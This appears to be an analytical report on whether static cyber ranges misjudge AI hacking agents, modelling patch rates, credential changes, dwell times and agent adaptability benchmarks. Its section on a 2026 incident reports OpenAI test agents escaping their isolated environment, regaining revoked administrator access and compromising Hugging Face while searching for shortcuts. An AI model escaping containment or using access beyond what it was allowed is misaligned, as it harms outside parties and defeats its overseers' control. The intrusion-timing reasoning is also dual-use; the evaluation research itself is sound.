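The first term covers a weakness that stays open, and the second covers one that had closed and opens again. If the weakness is certain to be open at the start, repeating the calculation for 30 days gives about a 44% chance that it is open at the end. An intruder who finds it and returns 30 days later is therefore more likely than not to find it closed.

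If the network also has 50 machines with no weakness at the start, the chance that a particular machine stays free of weaknesses for 30 days is 0.995³⁰, or about 86%. The chance that all 50 do is 0.995¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.05%. At least one new weakness is therefore almost certain to appear, even though each machine is six times less likely to develop one on a given day than a known weakness is to be closed. On day 30, about five of the 50 machines would have a weakness.

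The length of the intrusion makes a large difference:

| Time since the start | Known opening is open | A new opening has appeared among 50 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | over 99% | 2% |
| 1 day | 97% | 22% |
| 7 days | 81% | 83% |
| 30 days | 44% | over 99% |

At these rates, a frozen network would be a good substitute for a working one during a two-hour run but a poor one after a week, both for an agent relying on something it found on the first day and for an agent waiting for someone to make a mistake.

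A new opening helps a stuck agent only if it appears on a machine that could get the agent closer to the payroll database. If only one of the 50 machines could, the chance of such an opening within 30 days is 14%. With five such machines, it is 53%. The agent also has to rescan the machines from time to time to notice the opening, and in a working network the repeated scans might get it detected.

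The same numbers can go into the earlier formula for a changing network, where *q* is the share of successes that change turns into failures and *r* is the share of failures that it turns into successes. If success depends on a known weakness being open on day 30, *q* is 0.56. If a stuck agent also notices and uses any useful opening, *r* is 0.14 with one useful machine. The frozen score is then too high for agents that succeed in more than 20% of their attempts and too low for those that succeed in fewer. With five useful machines, the threshold rises to 48%.

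An agent also needs time to benefit from changes in the network. A language model can stop work and use almost no tokens until its next check, but a one-hour limit, or a range that never changes, makes waiting pointless. If the agent finds no way in and gives up, the evaluator can't tell whether it would have tried again a week later.

The evidence that neglect lets intruders in comes mostly from individual cases. Joseph Blount, the chief executive of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, told a Senate committee in June 2021 that he believed the criminals who attacked it that year had used an old remote-access profile that was not supposed to be in use. User turnover and service changes naturally leave such forgotten access behind, but one case can't establish how often intruders get in this way. The profile was also already old when the attackers used it, so a range builder could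 reproduce the weakness by planting a forgotten account in the snapshot. To show that frozen ranges understate what patient agents can do, we would need evidence that intruders use openings that appear after they arrive.

The return rates in Sarraute and colleagues' example don't fill this gap, because they are estimates chosen for an illustration. But the argument still holds if the rate is 0.2% a day, the lower of their two rates, instead of 0.5%. The chance that at least one of 50 machines develops a weakness within 30 days is then 95%.

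### What independent changes and constant rates leave out

All these calculations treat changes as independent, but real changes often come in groups. The IT team at the laboratory-equipment company installs the same updates on every laptop in one night. If the 50 machines always changed together, they would behave like a single machine, and the chance of a new opening within 30 days would drop from near certainty to 14%. A plan that relies on five facts for 20 steps would survive unchanged 82% of the time instead of 37% if the facts always changed together. Real networks fall between these extremes, so assuming independence exaggerates both how quickly an agent's knowledge expires and how often change gives it a new way in.

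Sarraute and colleagues deal with part of this. Their fuller model lets the version of one program depend on the version of another, with the operating system at the root, so an old system can rule out a new program. They still treat each machine as separate, reasoning that users control their own updates. That is less plausible where a central team manages the machines. Sarraute and colleagues noted in their earlier paper that an attacker who knows how some computers in a network are set up can infer something about the others. Schwartz and colleagues also assume that every property changes independently and at the same rate, and they list removing those assumptions as future work.

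The simplifications help limit calculations that grow very quickly. In the earlier paper, Sarraute and colleagues' solver ran out of memory at eight machines. They later solved one machine at a time and combined the answers, which let them plan attacks on networks of about 100 machines in under 37 seconds.

A constant daily rate also misrepresents a patch cycle. At 3% a day, a five-day attack has a 14% chance of losing a known weakness, whichever day it starts. Suppose instead that weaknesses close only on one night in every 30, and that each has a 60% chance of closing that night, which is about the same total over the month. A five-day attack then has a 60% chance of losing the weakness if it includes the update night, and no chance otherwise. An intruder who knows the schedule can avoid the risk by starting the morning after an update.

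Weaknesses also close at different rates. An average closing rate of 3% a day might mean that half of them close at 6% a day and nobody ever fixes the other half. In that case, 58% of the original weaknesses would stay open for all 30 days, compared with 40% if every one closed at the average rate. Most of those still open would be on neglected machines. If an agent could recognise those machines and base its plan on them, ordinary change would disrupt it much less than the average suggests.

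## How fast networks change, and how long AI intrusions last

The daily rates in the calculations so far were guesses. Measurements exist for software flaws, and they resemble the last example, in which some weaknesses closed fairly soon and the rest never did.

### How quickly organisations install patches

Qualys, whose software finds unpatched flaws, contributed more than a billion anonymised records to Verizon's latest annual *Data Breach Investigations Report*. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes the results. The records cover flaws that attackers have already used somewhere, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists in a public catalogue. A flaw that affects 100 machines counts 100 times.

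In 2025, 35% of these flaws were still open 28 days after CISA listed them, up from 27% in 2024. For the earliest of the four years, Abbasi's totals give 45% (31 million open out of 68.7 million). Closing 3.7% of the open flaws each day would leave 35% open after 28 days, so the 3% in the earlier illustration was about right.

The real rate is not constant, though, because about 9% of the flaws in 2025 stayed open with no prospect of an early fix. If this 9% never close and the others close at a steady rate, an agent that relies on a flaw from the day CISA lists it has a 42% chance of losing it within 14 days. The chance of losing it in the next 14 days falls to 35% if the flaw has already been open for 28 days, and to 7% after 90 days. By then, most of the remaining flaws are on machines that nobody is going to fix. A frozen range full of old software therefore resembles a neglected network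 more than a well-kept one.

Verizon's figures look worse. CyberScoop reports that the 13,000 or more organisations in the study fully fixed only 26% of the catalogue's flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Abbasi gives a median of 9 days from detecting a flaw to closing it. The two medians probably differ because a full fix requires an organisation to deal with every affected machine, while Qualys counts each machine separately. Both presumably leave out unfixed flaws. The count by machine matters if an agent needs one particular server to stay vulnerable. If any unpatched machine will do, the agent has until the organisation fixes the last of them.

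Other flaws may well stay open longer. Qualys's customers pay to find their flaws and have good reason to start with the ones attackers are using. Even so, they had fixed only 12.1% of the affected machines before CISA listed the flaw.

Attackers can also exploit a flaw before a patch exists. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response company Mandiant, estimates that attackers now do so seven days before the patch comes out, on average. An intruder who gets in that early has a week before the patch is available, plus the time the organisation takes to install it.

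These patching rates may rise. Verizon suggests that the data may show the limit of what organisations can achieve while people have to assess and approve every fix. Abbasi concludes that they need automated repair. Qualys has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the British government also wants faster fixes. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the National Cyber Security Centre now tells organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days". If they took 12 hours on average, an agent relying on a newly patched flaw would have a 71% chance of losing it during a 15-hour attack, compared with about 2% at the 2025 rate.

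### Passwords, settings and staff

An attack path usually depends on more than a software flaw. The example below therefore needs rates for other changes too, and these are assumptions, not measurements:

- A stolen password stops working at a rate of 1/90 a day, roughly as it would in a company that makes everyone choose a new one every 90 days.
- A setting that the path needs, such as an open firewall port, changes at a rate of 1/180 a day.
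- The person whose account the intruder is using leaves or changes role at a rate of 0.001 a day, so about 31% of staff do so within a year.

The last rate shows why user turnover can be noticeable without hindering an intruder much. In the imagined company of 200, someone leaves or changes role every five days on average. But the intruder needs the bookkeeper's account, and the chance that she leaves or changes role in a given fortnight is only 1.4%.

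Login sessions and network addresses can expire much sooner, depending on how an organisation sets them up. If a session lasts 12 hours, an agent that needs it for a 15-hour attack must log in again, even if nothing else on the network changes. The example leaves out these expiries because an agent that still has the password can usually log in again.

Intruders also look for access that lasts. Kutscher describes attackers stealing long-lived access tokens, which let software use an account without a password, and creating administrator accounts exempt from password changes. A rate based on ordinary password changes would overestimate how quickly such intruders lose access.

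### How long agents work in ranges

Many range tests end within a working day. Liu and colleagues limit the number of steps and also stop every task after two hours. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues allowed about eight hours on PRO Labs, and their agent finished one of the two labs in 77 minutes. They set no time limit on the professional exercises from CYBER RANGES.

AISI usually limits tokens rather than time, so the length of a run depends on how fast the model works. Runs on its newer ranges can last much longer than a working day. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, an imitation of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a route through it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.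 The median run took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra.

GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run. At the pace of that run, the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed on The Last Ones would last about 21 hours. A faster model finishes the same range in less time, so a real network would change less during the run and a frozen one is a closer approximation of it. But a frozen network also hides one advantage of speed, because it has no updates or password changes to disrupt a slower model.

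For Zero Energy, the age of the software may matter more than the lack of changes during a run. AISI published the results in December 2026, but the range's updates dated from before September. If a flaw had entered CISA's catalogue on 1 September, organisations patching at the pace in Qualys's records would have fixed about nine in ten affected machines by 1 December. It is unclear how much the old software helped the models, since they devised new techniques during their runs.

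Zero Energy also had an accidental router misconfiguration, the kind of weakness that configuration drift produces. It let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines in front of them. On a frozen range, models can exploit such a mistake until the evaluators notice it.

### How long intruders stay

The intrusions that ranges imitate can last far longer than a run. AISI notes that a real attack across several parts of a network takes human experts many hours, days or weeks. An intrusion's length is usually measured by dwell time, the number of days from the intruder's arrival to detection. Kutscher gives a median of 14 days for the cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage cases and also for those involving North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false identities. Some intruders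 using BRICKSTORM, a program that maintains their access to network equipment, stayed for nearly 400 days.

Mandiant attributes the rise in the median to intruders who stay hidden for long periods, often in routers and other equipment that lacks the usual monitoring. Humans probably carried out most of these intrusions, since Kutscher does not think AI was directly responsible for the breaches of 2025. The data also covers only intrusions serious enough for Mandiant to investigate.

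Dwell time is a poor guide to how long an attack path has to last. A spy who stays for 122 days may have reached the right mailbox in the first week and spent the rest of the time reading it. After that first week, the spy still needs access, but not every password and flaw used to get it. BRICKSTORM routinely survives restarts and standard clean-up work, according to Kutscher, so a monthly update might not remove it.

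Criminals have also shortened one of the delays during which their access could expire. Some groups specialise in gaining access to networks and pass it to others, who steal data or demand a ransom. The median time between first access and handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for material that would help them solve their test tasks. OpenAI later published a detailed chronology, which includes earlier activity in its own systems:

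| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to an internal OpenAI service that supplies software packages |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads staff to the activity, but they let the evaluation continue |
| 4 July | The agents' heavy use makes the service unavailable |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the service offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
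| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet by another route |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | Agents in a separate run regain administrator access at OpenAI with material left from the earlier activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and begins containing them |

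The length of the intrusion depends on when one starts counting. The Decoder, drawing on Hugging Face's forensic analysis, reports about 17,600 actions over two and a half days. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack from 9 to 13 July. Containment came 24 days after the first administrator access at OpenAI, but no single agent worked for that long. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a swarm of short-lived test environments, and the agents in them passed credentials and results to one another. A range that starts every run from a clean snapshot would treat each agent's work as a separate attempt, even though the whole effort lasted weeks.

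The clearest interruption came on 5 July, when OpenAI found signs of an intruder and revoked the agents' access, which was a defender action. The revocation closed one route, but later agents found another. Agents were on the internet three days after the revocation, and the evaluations were not running for about two of those days.

OpenAI's day-by-day account of 8 to 13 July mentions no routine update, expired password or staff departure that stopped the agents. They had more access than they needed. On 10 July, one agent found credentials for 14 Hugging Face users that had been exposed in a public dataset and still gave write access to the platform. Routinely replacing old credentials might have made some of them useless before the agents arrived. Hugging Face revoked and replaced credentials in response to the intrusion, and by 20 July it had already replaced two that OpenAI found among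 the agents' files.

Change in the outside world may even have helped the agents. On 19 July, agents gained further access inside OpenAI through a recently published flaw in the operating system of the machine they were running on. A patient agent could benefit in a similar way if a weakness became usable while it was already inside. But this example is only suggestive, because a "recently" published flaw could have become public before or after the first agents got in.

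The agents also moved too quickly for most ordinary network changes to disrupt them. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several groups of servers. Over the whole two and a half days, they averaged almost five actions a minute. Forlini reports that most of those actions failed, but Hugging Face's investigators stressed how fast AI agents can switch to another path when one fails.

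One incident can't show how AI intrusions usually go. OpenAI had trained the main model involved to be unusually persistent, and many copies were working at once. A single agent with one stolen password would have had fewer alternatives if that password stopped working.

### How often change would break an attack path

A simple survival calculation puts the rates and durations together. It resembles the information-decay model, but counts days instead of steps and gives each fact its own rate. If an attack path needs several things to stay as they are, and they change independently at daily rates *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, the chance that all of them last *T* days is

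exp(−*T*(*r*₁ + *r*₂ + …)).

Suppose the path needs one unpatched flaw, one password, one setting and one employee's account. Qualys's 2025 figure gives a rate of 0.0375 a day for the flaw. Adding the assumed rates for the other three brings the total to about 0.055 a day.

The last column of the table gives the chance that change breaks all of three such paths, if they share nothing.

| Duration | Example | One path breaks | All three paths break |
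|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Time limit on MHBench | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 15.4 hours | GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy | 3.5% | under 0.1% |
| 42.6 hours | GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy | 9% | 0.1% |
| 2.5 days | Agents' activity at Hugging Face | 13% | 0.2% |
| 14 days | Median dwell time in Mandiant's 2025 cases | 54% | 16% |
| 30 days | A monthly patch cycle | 81% | 53% |
| 122 days | Median dwell time for espionage | over 99% | over 99% |

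The assumed rates have a modest effect on the results. Halving all three lowers the 14-day figure for one path from 54% to 48%, and doubling them raises it to 64%. Using the patching rates Abbasi gives for the other years produces figures between 48% and 59%.

The figures for two weeks or more are probably too high for many intrusions. If the important part of an intrusion takes 13 hours, as it did at Hugging Face, there is about a 3% chance that a network change breaks a single path during that time, even if the intruder then stays for months.

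### Update nights and alternative routes

The table spreads patching evenly over the month. Qualys's records combine many organisations, so their total falls fairly smoothly even if each organisation installs updates in a few large batches, as the laboratory-equipment company does on its monthly update night.

A 42.6-hour run that starts at a random time has about a 6% chance of including that night. If the run misses it, the flaw stays open and the chance of a break from the other three causes is about 3%. If the run includes it, and the update closes 65% of the flaws an intruder might be using, the chance of a break is 66%. The 9% in the table doesn't describe either case, and a frozen network is a very good approximation for most runs of this length but a bad one for the few that include an update night.

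The timing of updates also matters in real intrusions. Microsoft releases most of its security updates on the second Tuesday of the month, which in July 2026 was the 14th, the day after the Hugging Face intrusion ended. The affected servers ran Linux, so the date probably made no difference. But an equally short attack on an office of Windows machines could have started after one monthly release and ended weeks before the next.

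Fewer people also join, leave or ask for new permissions on weekends, and Hugging Face says the agents spread through its systems over a weekend. But some IT teams save disruptive maintenance for weekends, so an intruder can't assume that nothing will change.

Network changes are less damaging to an agent that has alternative paths. Within 14 days, an agent with one path has a 54% chance of losing it, while an agent with three independent paths has a 16% chance of losing all three. The agent doesn't need to know all three at the start if it can find another when the first one fails.

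Real paths are seldom fully independent, since one password change or one night of updates can break several together. The true figure for three paths should therefore usually lie between 16% and 54%. The agents at Hugging Face were probably nearer the lower end because they had many credentials and many copies searching at once.

### How long a frozen network is good enough

If there is a single path and changes happen at average rates, the chance of a break reaches 5% after about 22 hours, 10% after nearly two days and 50% after 12.5 days. The effect on a score depends on how often the agent would succeed on a frozen network. If every break spoils the attack, an agent that finishes 60% of its runs on a frozen network would finish about 54% when runs last 42.6 hours and 28% when they last 14 days.

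A drop from 60% to 54% is small compared with the uncertainty in most range results, since ten attempts leave a margin of about 30 points either way. Running more attempts would shrink that margin but wouldn't remove the drop, because it shifts every score in the same direction. Even so, evaluators would need a great many attempts before the drop became their main source of error. A drop to 28%, however, could change what a government concludes about a model.

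The calculation is different for an agent that is stuck and needs a new weakness to continue. At the earlier illustrative rate of 0.5% a day for each machine, if a new weakness on any of five machines would let the agent continue, the chance that one appears is about 6% in two and a half days and 30% in 14 days. If only one machine would help, the chances are about 1% and 7%.

Freezing the network is therefore a fair approximation for attacks of up to about two days, as long as they don't include an update night. That covers the hour-long and day-long runs that evaluators mostly use, and GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy. For attacks lasting between two days and a week, freezing is still reasonable if the agent has several separate routes, but doubtful if the agent depends on one password or flaw. After two weeks, an agent with a single route is more likely than not to have lost it,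 and a stuck agent may well have gained one.

These limits apply to the length of the intrusion evaluators want to study, which may be much longer than the run. A 15-hour run on a frozen network is a fair test of a 15-hour attack, but it can't show whether the same agent would keep its access for 122 days unless the evaluators compress months of change into those 15 hours.

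## Whether AI agents do worse when their surroundings change

The estimated fall from 60% to 28% over a 14-day attack was based on the harsh assumption that an agent fails whenever a change breaks its attack path. A capable agent might notice that the bookkeeper's password has stopped working, find another one and carry on. The error from testing agents in a range that never changes therefore depends on how often they can recover.

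Let *b* be the chance that change breaks the path, and *s* the share of breaks from which the agent recovers. An agent that finishes a share *p* of its attempts on a frozen network then finishes

*p*(1 − *b*(1 − *s*))

of them on a changing one, leaving aside any new openings. The table applies the earlier rates for a single path to an agent that finishes 60% of its attempts on the frozen network.

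| Length of attack | Agent never recovers | Recovers half the time | Recovers 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42.6 hours | 54% | 57% | 59% |
| 14 days | 28% | 44% | 57% |
| 30 days | 11% | 36% | 55% |

These figures allow for only one break per attack, so they overstate how well the agent would do over a month, when its replacement route could break too. The difference between the columns is still large. A frozen range is a fair guide even to attacks that last for weeks if agents nearly always recover, but a poor guide to attacks longer than a few days if they seldom do.

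### METR's messier tasks

METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, has studied what makes a task harder for an agent than its length would suggest. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) rated software and research tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the agent has to seek out information and whether it is likely to make an irreversible mistake. A task gets one point for each factor.

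One of the factors is a dynamic environment. A task has this factor if, for a significant part of the task, its surroundings change in ways that matter to success even when the agent does nothing. This definition is close to that of a changing range.

The average task scored 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. The researchers thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among the software tasks, each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower than expected from the task's length. Taken at face value, this means that adding change to a frozen range, which adds one point, would cut a success rate of 60% to about 52%.

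But the 8.1 points is an average over very different difficulties, because Kwa and colleagues added the factors together and didn't estimate each one's effect. Few of the tasks can have had a dynamic environment, since *Against the METR graph*, in Transformer, quotes METR as saying that its task environments typically don't change significantly unless the agent acts on them. The figure therefore comes mostly from other kinds of mess. The total messiness score also explained only about a quarter of the variation that remained after allowing for task length.

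A changing network might also add more than one point, because another factor on METR's list is whether it is hard to tell if the agent's own actions caused an effect. An intruder whose password suddenly stops working has this problem.

Kwa and colleagues deliberately made one task messier, in which an agent had to find a fact in a collection of documents. In the original version, the researchers told the agent to look in "the AR report", though the file was actually named "ARA report". In the messier version, they didn't name the report, and they replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones. Human experts took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely and found the file more often. An agent that relies on slightly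 wrong information can do worse than one that starts with none, and an intruder with out-of-date notes faces the same risk.

Agents' success rates improved at a similar pace on cleaner and messier tasks, and the gap between the two groups did not close. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025.

The way agents fail did change from GPT-4 to the newer o1. The researchers read a sample of failed attempts and found that GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31, but o1 had done so in only 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The samples aren't quite comparable, because o1 failed on harder tasks. If a password had stopped working, GPT-4 might have kept trying it, while o1 might have stopped looking for another.

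Kwa and colleagues warn that they chose the factors partly because these seemed hard for the models of the time, so they may have overestimated the penalty, and it may not apply to much later models. In January, METR (2026) published a note by one of the study's main authors. The note still lists messiness among the ways its tasks differ from real work, but gives no new estimate of the effect.

### A simulated phone that keeps changing

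*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, more directly tests how agents handle change. It gives them errands to carry out on a simulated phone with 12 apps. The phone's clock keeps running while the model generates its next action, so a message can arrive or a deadline can pass before the agent acts.

People wrote 800 scenarios in five groups, each focused on one ability. In an adaptability scenario, for example, the agent arranges to view a property with a friend and has to update the calendar if she suggests another time. In a time scenario, it asks colleagues who will order a cab and orders one itself if nobody replies within three minutes.

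The researchers also made two altered versions of each of 160 scenarios, adding 320 and bringing the total to 1,120. One version adds noise by making tools fail at random or start to require different inputs, and by introducing irrelevant events such as spam emails. The other replaces the apps with AI agents that the main agent has to instruct. The table gives the percentage of scenarios that four of the stronger models completed. Execution scenarios require a long series of actions in the right order. The overall score also counts groups that the table leaves out.

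| Model | Execution | Adaptability | Time | Noise | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 69.2 | 40.4 | 0.0 | 35.4 | 42.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | 62.1 | 42.1 | 8.5 | 31.2 | 37.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 17.5 | 7.3 | 20.4 | 25.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 34.2 | 24.0 | 0.8 | 18.8 | 20.1 |

GPT-5 had the best overall score, 42.1%, although Froger and colleagues report that an average human annotator can solve every task. All four models did much worse on adaptability than on execution. The two groups contain different tasks, though, so the drop of 20 to 30 points for the two best models doesn't isolate the effect of change.

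The comparison is slightly better for noise, because the noisy scenarios are altered copies of ordinary ones. GPT-5 averaged about 48% over the five original groups. If the 160 altered scenarios are a fair sample of those groups, noise lowered its average by about 13 points, or a little over a quarter of its successes. By the same calculation, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost a similar proportion.

GPT-5 scored 0% on the time scenarios because it thought for too long. When the researchers stopped the clock while it was thinking, its score rose to 34.4%. With the clock running, lowering its reasoning effort improved its score slightly on these scenarios (to 5.2% at the lowest setting) but made it much worse on most others.

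This weakness matters less for intrusion than you would expect from the score of zero, because Gaia2's deadlines can be a few minutes away, whereas patches and staff changes usually take days to affect an attack path.

Some attack techniques depend on quick reactions. In a man-in-the-middle attack, for example, the attacker intercepts traffic between two machines while they are communicating. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025), a comparison of language-model agents in penetration testing, reports that every agent failed at this attack because none could interpret or respond to short-lived network conditions. The models tested included GPT-4, so current agents may do better.

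The adaptability scores are harder to apply to intrusions. Gaia2 probably makes change easier to notice than it would be for an intruder. In the property example, the instructions warn the agent that the friend may change the plan, and the phone notifies agents of important events, whereas an intruder would get no warning that the bookkeeper is about to resign. But Gaia2 is also stricter, because its automatic checker requires the agent to complete every necessary action correctly, while an intruder can often try several wrong routes and still get in.

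All the models in the table came out in 2025, and comparable scores for the leading models of 2026 are hard to find. Newer evidence addresses the narrower question of whether an agent notices that something it has already read is no longer true.

### Noticing that something has changed

In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and Singh (2026) had an AI agent book clinic appointments, and changed a value it needed after it had seen the value but before it could act on it. Claude Opus 5, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, succeeded in none of 16 tasks. It succeeded in 2 when the researchers reminded it to check the source again, and in 15 when they showed it the updated value.

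The improvement from 0 to 2 could easily be chance (Fisher test, p = 0.48), but the improvement from 2 to 15 is unlikely to be. The model could do the task with the new information but almost never retrieved it. These results would put the same model in the first or last column of the table at the start of this section, depending only on whether it received the new information.

Sixteen tasks with one model and one kind of office work are a narrow basis for a conclusion about hacking. An agent that books from an outdated value may also get no error, and so have little reason to suspect a problem, whereas a server immediately rejects an outdated password.

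In *DynaWeave*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) build tasks in which something changes partway through, and they class the changes as loud, silent or partial. The agent gets explicit notice of a loud change but has to discover a silent one for itself. A partial change reveals only some of what has happened.

At the laboratory-equipment company, a changed password would be a partial change for an intruder, because the login fails but the error message doesn't give the reason. The payroll move could be silent. If the old server keeps running for a few weeks with last month's data, the agent may copy an outdated file and consider the job done. A forgotten firewall port is also silent, since nobody announces it. Loud changes are rarer, but an intruder who can read staff email might see the IT team's notice about the monthly updates.

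Current agents often fail to work out what happened when a change is partial. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied agents that work through a command line, as intruders usually do. They took tasks that agents could already solve and altered them so that an assumption behind a successful attempt no longer held, then checked that the tasks were still solvable. Agents did substantially worse on the altered versions. The agents often came across evidence of the change but failed to identify its cause and revise their approach.

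*STT-Arena* (2026) describes similar failures in simulated planning tasks. After a change, models kept to their original plan and repeated nearly identical tool calls instead of first checking the current situation. In one case, a model mistook a regulatory restriction for a technical fault and tried the wrong remedy. An intruding agent might similarly mistake a cancelled account for a typing error, and its repeated login attempts could set off an alarm.

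Long attacks add a further problem because the agent, or a series of agents, has to work from stored notes that may be out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents models with 400 scenarios about everyday topics in which new information makes an old memory invalid. Models struggled to recognise that a change in one fact should make them doubt related ones. In an attack, for example, if a bookkeeper leaves, her mailbox, access to shared drives and usual working hours may become useless to the intruder along with her password.

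An agent whose password is refused is therefore better off than Claude Opus 5 was without help, because it at least gets an error. But it is worse off than Opus 5 was when the researchers supplied the new value, because it learns only that the old password no longer works. It still has to find a new one or another route, which takes hacking skill and a network that contains another route. Recovery rates in real intrusions probably lie well inside the range from 0 to 15 out of 16, but no one has measured them.

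### Using a new opening

*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that a stuck agent will notice and use every opening that could help it. The earlier estimate of how often change rescues a stuck agent relied on that assumption.

Researchers planted complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks to see whether agents would use them. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in 79% to 81% of attempts but used it in only 37% to 50% of cases. In AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, agents found documentation for a command that would return the full solution in more than 90% of attempts, but they used the command in fewer than 7%.

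A frozen score is too low when the success rate is below a certain threshold. If a stuck agent uses only half of the openings available to it, that threshold drops from 48% to about 32% in the earlier 30-day example with five useful machines, and from 20% to about 11% with one. The claim that frozen ranges underrate patient agents still holds in that case, but for fewer agents.

But an agent may have ignored a ready-made solution because using it looked like cheating, and an intruder has no such reason to ignore an open port. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for such shortcuts. How well agents exploit unexpected openings may depend heavily on how their developers trained them.

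### Simulated attacks on changing networks

Researchers have also studied change in simulated intrusions, but mostly with smaller programs that learn by reinforcement, trying actions and adjusting to the rewards they receive. In many of these simulations, the network differs between attempts but stays fixed within each one. In *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability*, Simon, Libin and Mees (2025) generate a new network of five to eight machines for every attempt, and each machine's operating system and services stay the same until the attempt ends.

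In those conditions, programs with access to a record of their earlier observations learned up to four times faster than programs using other approaches. Such a record is reliable only while the network stays the same. A program trained this way learns to handle unfamiliar networks, but its training gives it no reason to check whether its earlier observations still hold.

DYNAS, a simulator that Hassan, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *DYNAS*, built for training attack programs, does change during an attempt. It adds four disturbances:

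- services become unavailable for a time and then return
- scans miss things that are there or report things that aren't
- actions run out of time
- an intrusion-detection system reacts to the attacker by isolating a machine, patching it or monitoring it more closely.

The first is the most like ordinary change. At the hardest setting, the probability of losing a service is 1%, the probability of a timeout is 1.5%, and scan error rates range from 1.5% to 7%. If the 1% applies at each step, a service the attacker needs has about a 37% chance of staying available for 100 steps in a row. Attempts by the trained programs lasted 113 to 255 steps on average, so an attacker would often lose a service it needs. However, a lost service comes back, so the attacker can succeed by waiting and trying again, which rarely works against a patch.

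Hassan and colleagues compared four programs on four types of network. Three of the programs, GNN, Invariant and Attention, choose each action directly. The fourth, Pen-DHRL, has one part that sets intermediate goals and another that chooses actions to reach them. The researchers trained each program under different conditions and always tested it with intrusion detection on. In one condition, all four disturbances were active from the start of training. In another, there were no disturbances for the first 30% of training, mild ones for the next 30% and the hardest setting for the rest. In a third, intrusion detection was off until the test.

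The table shows the range of average returns across the four types of network. A return is the total reward from one attempt, and a negative return means costs and penalties outweighed the gains.

| Program | All disturbances from the start | Disturbances in stages | No intrusion detection in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNN | −41 to −28 | 88 to 254 | 37 to 91 |
| Invariant | −560 to −458 | 98 to 263 | 5 to 67 |
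| Attention | −523 to −224 | 48 to 253 | −9 to 205 |
| Pen-DHRL | 31 to 217 | 83 to 249 | 29 to 200 |

When everything was switched on from the start of training, the three simpler programs had negative returns on all four networks, while Pen-DHRL's returns were positive on all four. With staged training, all four programs had positive returns on every network. On one network with 39 valuable machines, GNN captured an average of one without staged training and 28 with it.

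The programs in the first column apparently never learned to attack, so their 12 negative results aren't proof that attackers can't cope with a changing network. In the last column, programs that had never met intrusion detection in training still had positive returns in 10 of the same 12 combinations when they faced it in the test. Hassan and colleagues explain that an untrained program collects heavy penalties before it reaches anything valuable, so it has little reason to keep exploring. A language-model agent doesn't have this problem because it starts with a great deal of knowledge about hacking.

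The experiment also can't show the effect of service loss alone, because the researchers didn't vary it separately. Intrusion detection probably accounts for most of the penalties. Under DYNAS's scoring rules, a program loses points for every action and whenever the detection system responds. It loses no extra points when a service disappears, but the actions that depended on that service are wasted.

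### The missing experiment

Researchers don't seem to have published an experiment in which a language-model agent attacks a network while only patching, configuration drift or user turnover varies. The tests that isolate change use clinic bookings, phone errands and general command-line work, while those that involve intrusion either use programs other than language models or mix ordinary change with defence. Schwartz and colleagues' results suggest that expecting change helps an intruder, but their planning programs followed a mathematical rule that language models don't use.

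The results of such an experiment would also soon be out of date, because developers can train models to handle change. Yang and colleagues trained three small open-weight models from the Qwen3.5 family on 2,095 examples of an agent adapting to changes partway through a task. All three improved on Gaia2 and on two other benchmarks that involve change. The smallest went from completing 3% of tasks to 70% on CostBench, where tools change price or stop working during a task. Some of that gain probably came from learning to use the tools, since the model could barely do the tasks before training. But the largest of the three outscored Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 32.28 points to 32.19, on ToolMaze, a test of recovery from tool failures.

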